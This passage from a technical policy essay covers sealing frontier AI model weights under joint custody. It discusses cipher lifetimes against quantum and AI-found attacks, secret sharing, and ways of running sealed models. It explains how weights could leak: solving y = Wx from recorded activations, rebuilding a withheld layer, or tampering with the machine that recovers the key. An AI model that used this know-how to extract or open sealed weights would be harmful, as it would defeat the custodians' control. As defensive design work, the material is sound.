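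Other theoretical work has removed some obstacles. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) reduces the extra data the method needs and lets anyone, not only the sender, check a proof of deletion. Goyal and Raizes (2025) describe a test that detects theft of quantum data without damaging the data and could alert custodians. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) covers senders who have only an ordinary computer. Their messages are ordinary data that the recipient can keep forever, so an opponent with unlimited computing power could probably still recover the secret.

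Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi (2023) reported the first experiment in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion*. They sent single photons across a laboratory and had the receiver either read or delete the message. With photons carrying one bit each, 0.96% of the measurements were wrong, well below the 11% at which the method stops being secure. With photons that could take eight values, the error rate was 7.2%, against a limit of 24.7%. However, the receiver could not store the photons and had to choose whether to read or delete the message as they arrived.

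A custodian would have to store quantum key shares for years. *Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (Sa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the record for storing light at the single-photon level as 27.6 seconds, the time in which the signal falls to about 37% of its initial strength. After five minutes, about one photon in 50,000 would be left. Stronger pulses of light have lasted about an hour in the same material. *Practical quantum tokens* (2026) cites 18 hours for such memories, but that is how long the atoms stay in step, which is only one of the conditions for getting a photon back. A share that has to last ten years needs storage more than ten million times longer than the 27.6-second record.

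Better memories still wouldn't extend the guarantee to the weights. A model exists as ordinary data from the first day of its training, and any copy made then would remain usable whatever later happened to a quantum share. Encoding the weights in photons afterwards would not change that, and would take about 300 years for a 1 TB model at the 2023 experiment's rate of roughly 1,000 photons per second. The file key is also ordinary data inside the sealing machine, and again whenever a quorum opens the model. At most, quantum shares could prove that custodians gave up their part of a key that nobody had ever used or copied.

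### Shares that expire unless custodians renew them

In the arrangements described so far, the custodians must act to erase the model. An agreement could instead have the shares expire on a fixed date unless the custodians renew them. Each module would hold its share in memory that needs constant power, and would cut the power after, say, a year. Before then, a quorum of custodians could sign a renewal, refresh the shares and start another year.

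Expiry dates on key shares work even when a government collapses, stalls, or refuses to carry out an agreed destruction, and they clear up shares that everyone has forgotten. Custodians who want to keep the model have to persuade the others every year. Expiry does not solve the problem of secret copying, because a custodian that has extracted its share from the module can ignore the date, so the modules still need the same inspections.

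The main drawback is the risk of losing the model by accident. Suppose each of seven custodians has a 5% chance of missing a yearly renewal, and any five can renew and issue new shares to those who missed it. The model is lost if three or more miss the same renewal. The chance of that is about 0.4% a year, or 3.7% over ten years. That is tolerable, but it assumes custodians miss renewals independently, and a war or pandemic could keep three or more away at once. If such an event had a 3% chance of happening each year, the risk of losing the model this way over ten years would be about 26%.

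A grace period would reduce the danger. The modules could allow renewal every three months but erase their shares only after two years without a renewal, so a single missed meeting would not trigger erasure. However, a model everyone had agreed to abandon could remain available for up to two years.

Expiry also gives custodians who refuse much more power. With a quorum of five of seven, three custodians can always block an opening, but normally they can change their minds later. If the shares expire, three custodians who refuse to attend will destroy the model, and they could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. A state that had reluctantly sealed its best model would probably reject such terms or insist on a long grace period.

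## How long the encryption must hold

The encrypted file still exists after the custodians destroy their key shares. Copies may remain in ordinary storage in several countries, and a thief may have taken another. Anyone with a copy can keep it until somebody breaks the encryption, so the erasure is effective only as long as the encryption holds.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries already collect encrypted communications to decrypt later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Everybody would know that a sealed frontier model was worth keeping, whereas a spy who stores intercepted messages has to guess which ones will matter later.

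### Trying every key

The simplest attack is to try file keys one at a time. Checking a guess is easy, because a weights file begins with a header in a known format, and only the right key turns the first blocks of ciphertext into that header. But the attacker would have to try about 6 × 10^76 keys on average, which would take about 2 × 10^51 years at a billion billion guesses per second. Better chips wouldn't help enough, because an ordinary computer at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10^−21 joules whenever it erases a bit. Just counting to 2^256 would therefore take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years.

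A quantum computer could search for the key faster with an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. The computer holds all the possible keys at once, each with an amplitude, a number whose square is the chance of reading out that key. With four possible keys, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The algorithm first flips the sign of the right key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. It then replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus the old value. The three wrong keys get 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the right one gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so reading the result always gives the right key.

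Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4) × √N rounds to search N possible keys, or 2.7 × 10^38 rounds for a 256-bit key. If each round took a microsecond, which is optimistic for the attacker, the search would last about 8 × 10^24 years. A hundred quantum computers would be only ten times as fast as one, so finishing within ten years would take about 7 × 10^47 machines for a 256-bit key and two billion for a 128-bit key.

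These figures apply only if the attacker has found no flaw in AES and has to guess the file key itself. The wrapped copy of that key may be much easier to decrypt.

### How Shor's algorithm would undo the erasure

If the custodians use ElGamal encryption, their joint public key is y = g^x (mod p). The joint private key x stays private only as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve it.

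Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern in the function

F(a, b) = g^a × y^b (mod p)

Because y = g^x, raising a by x and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. In the small example used for key generation, g is 2, p is 23 and y is 9. F(1, 2) is 2 × 81 = 162, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, and F(6, 1) is 64 × 9 = 576, which also leaves 1. Here a rose by 5 while b fell by 1, so the private key is 5. With numbers as large as those used in practice, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find such a match. A quantum computer can calculate F for all pairs together, then extract the pattern with a Fourier transform, a mathematical tool for finding frequencies in a signal.

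The work a quantum computer must do to break an RSA key grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so a key twice as long is only about eight times as hard to break. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the quantum version of bits, could break 2048-bit RSA in under a week. Experts cited in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) say quantum computers are still years away from use outside research laboratories.

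Once such a machine works, anyone who kept the encrypted weights, the wrapped file key and the joint public key could compute x and open the model. They could do this even if all seven custodians had melted their key shares years before, or had since rewrapped the file key with a better method.

The custodians can make this attack harder by guarding the wrapped file key, which is less than a kilobyte under ElGamal. They could keep it in their vaults instead of beside the encrypted weights, and destroy it along with their shares. Audits of the sealing machine would then have to change, because the parties could no longer publish its wrapped keys for everyone to check. The machine could publish a hash of each key, and only inspectors would see the keys themselves. But the custodians would do better to use a wrapping that Shor's algorithm can't break.

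### Post-quantum wrapping in 2026

NIST published its first standard for this purpose, ML-KEM, in 2024. Its public key amounts to a large set of equations in secret numbers, with a small random error added to each equation. School algebra could solve the equations if not for the errors, which make the problem equivalent to finding certain points in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. There is no known practical way to do that with an ordinary or quantum computer.

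The sealing machine wraps a file key by first using the public key to create a random 256-bit secret and a short message. Only someone with the private key can recover the secret from the message. The machine then encrypts the file key with the secret. In ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, the public key and the message are 1,568 bytes each.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to use post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole transition by 2035, Matishak and Martin reported. The NSA has its own list of approved algorithms for military and intelligence systems, CNSA 2.0, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Custodians should consider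 this warning when they buy hardware modules that might have to hold a share for twenty years.

Quantum-resistant threshold decryption is still at the proposal stage, so the safest choice for now is to split the file key itself and encrypt each piece to one custodian's ML-KEM key.

### Attacks that AI found

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found two new attacks, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was evaluating. Signatures don't hide data, so this attack would not expose a sealed model. The other was a faster attack on AES-128 cut down to seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The full AES-128 applies ten rounds to each block of data, and AES-256 applies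 fourteen.

Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the AES result is harder to check, because even with a machine-checkable proof, an expert has to judge whether the theorem is worded correctly. Custodians could face the same difficulty with AES-256. Nobody could run an attack that took 2^200 steps, so custodians would have to decide how worried to be about a purely theoretical result.

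On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind behind ML-KEM, whose repeating patterns keep the keys short. Anthropic had first shown the work to outside cryptographers, who responded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If n is the size of each structured component, the number of quantum operations the attack needs grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower growth than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gets its extra security by adding components. The attack would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-KEM, far more than guessing an AES-256 key with Grover's algorithm.

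CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will make ML-KEM easier to break. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and run in slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream encryption schemes based on unstructured lattices, which use longer keys, and some of its results strengthen the case for these schemes.

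Other findings remain secret. On 2 December ONCD, NSA and CISA, the American agencies for cyber policy, signals intelligence and civilian network defence, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that nobody had broken 2048-bit RSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

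In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

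Engineers disagree about which methods are affected. The NSA told operators to look for systems that use 256-bit elliptic curves, a popular basis for short public keys. From this, Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026) replies in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the agency's earlier guidance already excluded those curves, so it would have listed them even without a new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The official statements don't settle the matter, but custodians can avoid the question because Shor's algorithm already rules out all of these methods for a file that must stay secret for decades.

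Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that ciphers become trusted by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the point about containment is strong when applied to an arms agreement, because China could find the same weaknesses and keep quiet about them.

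The secrecy also means that some custodians know more than others. An American custodian might know that a particular wrapping is weak when its Chinese counterpart does not. Each side therefore has a reason to want protection that doesn't rely on a single cipher, or on any cipher.

### Two ciphers and two wrappings

The sealing machine could encrypt the weights with AES-256 and then encrypt the result with an unrelated cipher, such as ChaCha20, using a second random key. Both ciphers can work by generating a stream of random-looking bits and XORing it with the data. An attacker would have to remove both streams, so the file stays secret if either cipher remains unbroken. The keys must be independent, because otherwise an attacker who broke one cipher might learn the key to the other.

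A sealed model needs only a few wrappings in its lifetime, so the custodians can use methods with large keys and a long record, whereas a website has to keep its keys small because it sends them to every visitor. Classic McEliece has public keys of about a megabyte, and its basic design dates from 1978. Unlike ML-KEM, it does not use lattices. The machine could create a secret with each method, hash the two together, and use the result to wrap the file keys, so that unwrapping them would require both secrets.

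Suppose that over thirty years each cipher has a 1% chance of failing and each wrapping method a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, but if they were right, a second method would help most with wrapping, where failure is more likely.

| Chance that the encryption fails | One wrapping | Two wrappings |
|---|---|---|
| One cipher | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Two ciphers | 10.0% | 1.0% |

A second cipher is nearly useless if the same weak wrapping protects both keys. CIRG likewise recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken method quickly. Quick replacement does much less for a sealed model because it doesn't protect copies that a thief already has, so the second method has to be in place from the start.

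This hedge needs almost no extra storage, but encrypting a terabyte twice on a slow, inspectable chip would take about 56 hours instead of 28, and inspectors would have more code to check. The table is also optimistic because it treats failures as independent. An AI system good enough to break one method might break a second in the same year.

### Guarding the ciphertext

The custodians could also treat the encrypted file as if it were readable and keep it in a few guarded vaults. After destroying their key shares, they would melt the drives. Breaking the encryption later would then help only someone who had already stolen a copy.

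Guards and vaults cost far more than encryption, and a few small lapses can defeat them. If three sites each have a 1% chance per year of an unnoticed theft, the chance of at least one theft in twenty years is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Using a single site would reduce this to 18%, but a fire there could destroy the model while the parties still wanted it.

### Sharing the whole file

Shamir's formula works on any number, so the sealing machine can apply it to the weights themselves. It would divide a 1 TB model into about 31 billion blocks of 32 bytes, hide each block in its own random polynomial, and give every custodian one value per block. If recovering the model required five of nine custodians, any four would learn nothing about the weights from their combined shares, no matter how powerful their computers were or what anyone discovered about ciphers.

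Each share is as large as the model, so nine shares take up 9 TB. That much storage is cheap, and it is no more than the custodians would need if each kept a copy of the ciphertext. The randomness is harder to supply, because a quorum of five requires four random numbers for every block, or 4 TB of truly random data. If the machine stretched a short seed into 4 TB with a cipher, the shares would be only as safe as that cipher. Each party could instead bring 4 TB of its own random numbers on a drive, and the machine could combine them with XOR, which would be safe as long as one party was honest. Couriers would then have to carry the shares by hand, because sending them over an encrypted link would mean relying on ciphers again.

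To erase the model, at least five of the nine custodians would each have to destroy a terabyte instead of 32 bytes. This takes longer, but the erasure doesn't have to be complete. Suppose all nine wipe their drives and a random 1% of blocks survives on each. An attacker who collected the remains could rebuild a block only if it had survived on at least five drives. That would happen for about one block in 80 million, leaving about 12 KB of the model. If the key were divided instead, five surviving 32-byte shares would give the attacker the whole model.

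A terabyte of data is also harder to hide than a key, both from people and from proofs of secure erasure. But a custodian could still copy its drive in an afternoon, so the inspections would have to continue.

Dividing the model itself instead of the key would make the model harder to open. Five custodians would have to bring a total of 5 TB to one place, whereas with a divided key each sends a short number. Refreshing the shares would be harder still, because each of the nine custodians would have to send 1 TB to each of the other eight, a total of 72 TB by courier.

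The parties could combine the two approaches by splitting the encrypted file into shares in this way and dividing its key separately. Destroying the key shares would make the model unreadable within seconds, and the custodians could melt the drives over the following weeks. An attacker would have to collect five file shares and get past the encryption.

### Krawczyk's shorter shares

In 1993 Hugo Krawczyk showed how to make the shares much smaller. The machine encrypts the file with a random key and splits the key with Shamir's scheme. It then divides the ciphertext with Michael Rabin's 1989 method, which puts data in all of the polynomial's coefficients. In the earlier example, 42 + 17x + 5x², only 42 was data, and 17 and 5 were random. With Rabin's method all three would be data, so the five shares would carry three numbers instead of one.

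For a quorum of t, each custodian therefore stores

(size of the file) / t + (size of the key)

| Storage for a 1 TB model, quorum of 5 of 9 | Each custodian | Total | Exposure if the encryption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ciphertext and a key share | 1 TB + 32 bytes | 9 TB | One stolen copy gives the whole model |
| Krawczyk's method | 200 GB + 32 bytes | 1.8 TB | Five stolen pieces give the whole model, and fewer may give part of it |
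| Shamir's scheme on the weights | 1 TB | 9 TB | No encryption to fail; four stolen shares give nothing |

Krawczyk's method saves about 7 TB, which is hardly worth the trouble for one model. It would make more sense for a developer's whole archive of checkpoints, which could total hundreds of terabytes. Its main advantage over giving everyone a copy of the ciphertext is that a single theft doesn't give an attacker the complete file.

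### How long old weights stay valuable

Encryption has to last only as long as someone could gain from opening the model. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to match a given model. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take 4 × 10^22 operations after five years and 1.7 × 10^20 after ten. The sixteen H100 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could do the five-year run in about 75 days and the ten-year run in under eight hours, so nobody would then spend years breaking a cipher to get the old weights.

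Ho and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the rates in that range, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The table shows how long it would take for the cost of matching a $100 million model to fall to $100,000 if chip prices stayed the same.

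| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a $100 million model costs $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 5.3-fold | 4 |
| 3-fold | 6 |
| 1.8-fold | 12 |
| 1.1-fold | 72 |

A strict agreement would aim for something closer to the last row by halting research into better training methods, and the encryption would then have to last for decades. The agreement might also slow the development of AI systems that search for flaws in ciphers, but it would not stop work on quantum computers.

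Some dangers also fade faster than others. A model that is good at hacking loses some of its value as defenders fix the flaws it can find. One that can help design a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as people remain vulnerable. If an agreement prevented anyone from training a replacement, the old file might be the easiest way to get that help. For such a model, sharing the whole file would be worth the cost of the extra drives and couriers.

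## Opening or running sealed weights under joint control

Custodians who want to use a sealed model can release the weights, which means decrypting the file and giving someone a readable copy. Or they can run the model for an agreed purpose, such as safety research, and let only the answers out. A release is permanent, because the recipient can copy the file immediately. After a run, the custodians can wipe the machines and still have a sealed model, provided that nobody copied the weights during the run.

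Safety researchers who study how a model reaches its answers need its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates, as well as the answers themselves. But activations can reveal the weights. A typical step multiplies a list of d numbers, x, by a d × d grid of weights, W, to give y = Wx. Anyone who records x and y for d sufficiently varied tokens can solve for all d² weights. If d is 4,096, about six pages of text would be enough. Rather than release the activations, the custodians would do better to run the researchers' analysis software beside the model and release only its findings.

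### Decrypting the model in an inspected room

The simplest way to run a sealed model is to decrypt it on ordinary AI servers in a room that every party has inspected.

1. The parties agree on a written request that names the model, the software, the kind of questions and the end date.
2. Inspectors examine the servers, shield the room and cut every connection except one monitored link.
3. A quorum of custodians sends partial decryptions to a machine in the room. The machine combines them to recover the file key, while the joint private key stays in pieces.
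4. The machine decrypts the weights into the servers' working memory and never writes them to disk.
5. Researchers send questions over the link, and reviewers from each side read the answers before they leave.
6. The parties switch off the servers and wipe them.

The model runs at its usual speed, so the main burdens are guards, inspectors and time. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that nobody has built yet, which makes joint control the most realistic route for rivals in the near future. But they also list mutually trusted data centres among the things governments must start developing early.

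The weak point is the machine that recovers the file key. Someone who tampered with it could take the 32-byte key and use it to decrypt any stolen copy of the ciphertext.

### Releasing the key to hardware that proves its code

Companies can already run an encrypted model on someone else's servers. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure. The model's owner encrypts the weights, signs the software that may use them and writes a policy for releasing the key. The server's operator starts that software in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server with encrypted memory. A verifier then collects signed reports from the processor and the AI chips, each tied to a fresh random number. If the reports show the approved software, firmware and security settings, a key broker sends the key over a secure channel, and the machine decrypts the weights inside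 protected memory.

Custodians could replace the broker. Each would send its own random number and check the reports with its own verifier, so none would have to rely on another's check. Each would then encrypt its partial decryption so that only the approved machine could read it.

This protection slows models only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four B200 chips and about 3% slower on eight. Unsuitable settings increased the slowdown to 30–40%, and training on eight chips slowed by 10–13%. On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured slowdowns of 4–8%, which shrank as the chips handled more text at once.

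Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for a 1 TB model. Each can receive encrypted data at about 10 GB per second, so loading the model would take about 13 seconds if the storage could supply all eight at that rate.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the security held and measured only its overhead. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, but doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Researchers with physical access to trusted hardware have extracted its secrets. Custodians should therefore put such hardware inside the inspected room, where guards would keep attackers away from it. The hardware would also prevent the guards from getting the weights.

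### Computing on shares of the weights

With secure multi-party computation, no machine needs to hold the readable weights. Each party holds a random-looking share of every weight and of every number that encodes the question, and the parties compute the answer together.

Language models mostly add and multiply. Addition is easy because each party adds its own shares. For each multiplication, the parties use up two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all three of which they also hold as shares. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes this standard method. In a small example, two parties multiply a weight of 12 by an input of 7.

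| Number | Party 1's share | Party 2's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Input x | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Random a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Random b | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Product c = a × b | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Result w × x | 32 | 52 | 84 |

The parties subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, and their shares of b from their shares of w, then publish the differences. Everyone learns that x − a = 3 and w − b = 2. Since w × x = (b + 2) × (a + 3) = c + 3b + 2a + 6, each party uses its own shares to calculate a share of c + 3b + 2a, and party 1 adds the 6. Real systems take remainders after dividing by a large number, as Shamir's scheme does, so no one can learn anything about w or x from the published differences.

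This method suits custodians who hold shares of the whole file, provided that the sealing machine shared each weight separately. Any five could multiply their shares of a weight by the usual multipliers to get five numbers that add up to it. Custodians who hold only key shares would first have to decrypt the file, which would create the readable copy they wanted to avoid unless they ran the decryption jointly too. Joint decryption is possible in principle but would add a great deal of work.

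The main obstacle is speed. Zhao and Fang (2026) report in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* that Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, normally processes a 64-token question in less than a second but takes 170 seconds with CrypTen, a multi-party system. A 512-token question takes 429 seconds, which their own method cuts nearly in half. Steps other than adding and multiplying, such as turning scores into probabilities, account for over 77% of the time, according to Zhang and colleagues.

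The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first system to run a 7-billion-weight model this way needed about five minutes per token, and that most tests still use models no larger than BERT, a far smaller model from 2018. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about 12 hours per token, or five months for a 300-token answer.

Faster systems often make assumptions that rivals could not accept. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) beats the previous best method by 24–50%, but by default it treats the weights as public and protects only the question. Zhao and Fang assume that a trusted dealer supplies the random numbers. A dealer that knew the random number b and saw the published difference w − b could work out the weight w.

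Many systems also assume that the parties follow the rules and merely look at whatever they receive. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects against one party that cheats, but its tests of full models went only as large as BERT and GPT-2. With such protection, communication usually grows with the square of the number of custodians. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it grow in proportion to the number instead, so going from three custodians to seven multiplies the traffic by 2.3 rather than 5.4. It ran up to 18.9 times faster than earlier systems that resist cheating, but this is still far short of what a frontier model needs.

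### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. The sealing machine would encrypt the weights homomorphically under the joint public key. Later, a server would run a question through the encrypted model, and a quorum of custodians would decrypt the answer. The custodians could end use of the model at any time by refusing to decrypt its answers.

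Developers can encrypt either the weights or the user's question (*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, 2025). Most published measurements are for uses other than sealing weights, and the fastest recent systems encrypt the question. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 128 encrypted tokens through an 8-billion-weight model in 366 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. But their server holds the weights in readable form, so their system would not protect a sealed model. *Cerium* (2025) spreads the work over as many as eight chips and also leaves the weights with the server.

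With encrypted weights, the server would have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other throughout the model, which requires especially heavy computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), each fully encrypted pass through a model with 100 million weights takes several minutes. A trillion-weight model is ten thousand times larger.

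Custodians also cannot tell an encrypted answer from an encrypted weight. A dishonest server could submit the weights for decryption a few at a time and call them answers, so the custodians would need proof that each ciphertext came from the agreed calculation. CKKS, the encryption scheme that Fan and colleagues use, may also not stay secure for decades. It relies on structured lattices with much larger components than ML-KEM has, so Anthropic's November attack may weaken it more. Custodians should have that question settled before they use CKKS to protect a model for that long.

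### Keeping an essential layer at a monitored site

The parties could also split the model, keeping an essential layer at one monitored site and the rest at other sites. For every token, the other sites would have to send their intermediate results to the monitored site and wait for its reply. The monitored site could count the tokens and cut off the supply. This would let the parties control how much the model is used, much as binding the weights to approved chips would let them control where it runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists this kind of shared control over a model as an unsolved problem.

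*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) split Llama 3.1 8B between an owner and one or two remote sites. The owner kept the first and last layers and the part that turns words into numbers, about 1.5 billion of the 8 billion weights. Speed fell from about 40 tokens per second to between 2.7 and 4.3 with the rest on one remote site, and to about one with the rest on two. Keeping both parts in one building avoids internet delays. *SecureInfer* (2025) puts the sensitive parts in trusted hardware and the rest on an ordinary AI chip beside it. This setup took about twice as long as using the chip alone and produced 8.4 tokens per second.

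The other sites have most of the model in readable form and can try to rebuild the missing part. If that part were a single weight matrix W, they could solve for it using y = Wx after a few thousand tokens. A whole layer is harder, but they could train a replacement on the monitored site's replies. If this took a thousandth of the compute of a 10^25-operation training run, the sixteen unmonitored H100s allowed by MIRI's draft could finish it in about 18 days. The monitored site would therefore have to limit the number of replies it gives and keep a large part of the model instead of one layer.

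Homomorphic encryption might help with this, whereas ordinary encryption of the missing part would not solve it. In *PrivDNN*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) encrypt only the most important neurons, and users need the owner to decrypt those neurons' outputs. This took up to 97% less time and memory than encrypting the whole network. They tested a type of network used for images, so the result may not carry over to language models.

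Another approach scrambles the order of the numbers instead of encrypting them. *STIP* does this at nearly ordinary speed, with a delay of 31.7 milliseconds on LLaMA2-7B, and was tested on models with up to 70 billion weights. But *Hidden No More* describes an attack that recovered users' prompts, though not model weights, despite several defences based on scrambling or added noise. *STIP* also uses trusted hardware to protect the weights, but custodians should still be wary of any method that gains speed by giving up full encryption.

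The five routes also differ in what each party learns.

| Route | What the custodians see | What the machines' operator sees | What would expose the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected room | The request and the answers | Possibly everything | A tampered server |
| Attested hardware | Signed reports on the hardware and software | Encrypted traffic and power use | A flaw in the chip or a dishonest manufacturer |
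| Multi-party computation | Their own shares | The custodians are the operators | Collusion among enough custodians |
| Homomorphic encryption | Whatever they decrypt | The question, unless the user encrypts it | Custodians decrypting weights by mistake |
| Split model | Intermediate numbers and the token count | Most of the weights | Rebuilding the missing part |

### What custodians must check before they approve

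An inspected room and attested hardware are the only methods fast enough for a frontier model today, and both require the weights to be readable somewhere. Each opening therefore gives someone a chance to make a plaintext copy. If each opening carried a 1% risk of an unnoticed copy and the custodians opened the model four times a year for ten years, the chance of at least one such copy would be 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Destroying the key shares afterwards would not make that copy unreadable. The custodians could open the model less often by collecting requests and running them in one long session, but this would give an attacker in the room more time.

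With enough of the answers, a researcher could also train another model to imitate the sealed one, so the request should limit how much text may leave.

Approval by several people is not enough either. In the 2025 Bybit theft, the signers approved a different transaction from the one on their screens because the thieves had altered the web-based wallet software they shared. The signers' separate hardware devices displayed the transaction in a coded form that was hard to check by eye. Custodians therefore need a way to check requests that does not depend on shared software.

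Each custodian should be able to confirm five things with its own equipment:

- The wrapped file key matches the public record for the model in the request.
- The software's hash matches a copy that the custodian's engineers have read and built from source code.
- The hardware's signed report contains the custodian's own random number and the public key that will receive its partial decryption.
- The machine is in the agreed room, and inspectors have examined it.
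- The software enforces the limits on time, questions and outgoing data, and the parties have a plan for wiping the memory.

Custodians could then read the hashes to each other over a separate telephone line. A matching hash shows that the machine runs the approved code, but someone still has to check whether that code is safe, which is much easier when the program is short.

The system should refuse to release the key if any check fails. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires this, along with an audit log that leaves out prompts, responses, weights and keys. Leaving out prompts makes sense for a company with private customers, but custodians should log them because they need to know whether a safety test turned into weapons research. They could encrypt the log and split its key too.

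### When custodians leave, fall under pressure or disagree

If one custodian leaves a five-of-seven group, the other six can issue new shares and carry on. If three leave together, the remaining four cannot open the model or issue new shares unless a former partner helps. An agreement should therefore require departing custodians to give enough notice for a handover and to take part in it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which would be enough to distribute new shares but perhaps not to settle a dispute about who should receive them.

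An attacker who seizes one custodian's hardware module gets one of the five shares needed. If the other custodians find out in time, they can issue new shares and destroy the old ones. Coercion is harder to notice, because a threatened official may approve a request as if nothing were wrong. The modules could enforce a 30-day wait between approval and decryption, which would give the official or the other custodians time to object. A government that designed its own module might be able to skip the wait.

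The modules could also accept a duress code that erases the share. That would protect the model from theft, but it would also let an attacker destroy the model by frightening just three custodians into entering the code.

Suppose instead that four of the seven custodians form a bloc. The other three can still erase the model by destroying their shares. If one of them joins the bloc, the bloc will have the five shares needed to open the model, and the remaining two custodians can neither stop it nor erase the model. Because the three can only erase the model before one of them changes sides, a rumour that someone is about to do so could lead nervous custodians to destroy a model that nobody was going to steal. Splitting the key into two halves, one for each rival bloc, removes much of this pressure because neither bloc can open the model on its own.

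The opposite failure is that custodians deadlock when there is a good reason to open the model. Defenders might need it to find the software flaws that a hidden copy is exploiting. If each custodian independently has an 80% chance of supporting a justified request, the request will get at least five of seven approvals 85% of the time, but at least six only 58% of the time. A custodian may also withhold approval to win a concession on something unrelated.

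The parties could make running the model easier than releasing it by wrapping the file key separately under two keys. The first key would run the model and need four of seven shares, which would stay in modules that respond only to attested hardware with approved software. The second would release the weights and need six of seven shares. Four custodians who bypassed their modules could also release the weights, so the lower quorum is only as safe as the modules. To erase the model, the custodians would have to destroy at least four shares of the first key and two of the second. It would be less risky to agree in advance on a list of emergencies and the tests each would justify, though custodians could still refuse.

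### What each exit rule rewards

An agreement also has to settle what happens to the sealed models if it ends. This rule affects who wants to join the agreement and who wants to leave it.

| Exit rule | Who gains if the agreement ends | Effect on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Return each model to its developer | The state with the strongest sealed model | Leading states give up less by joining |
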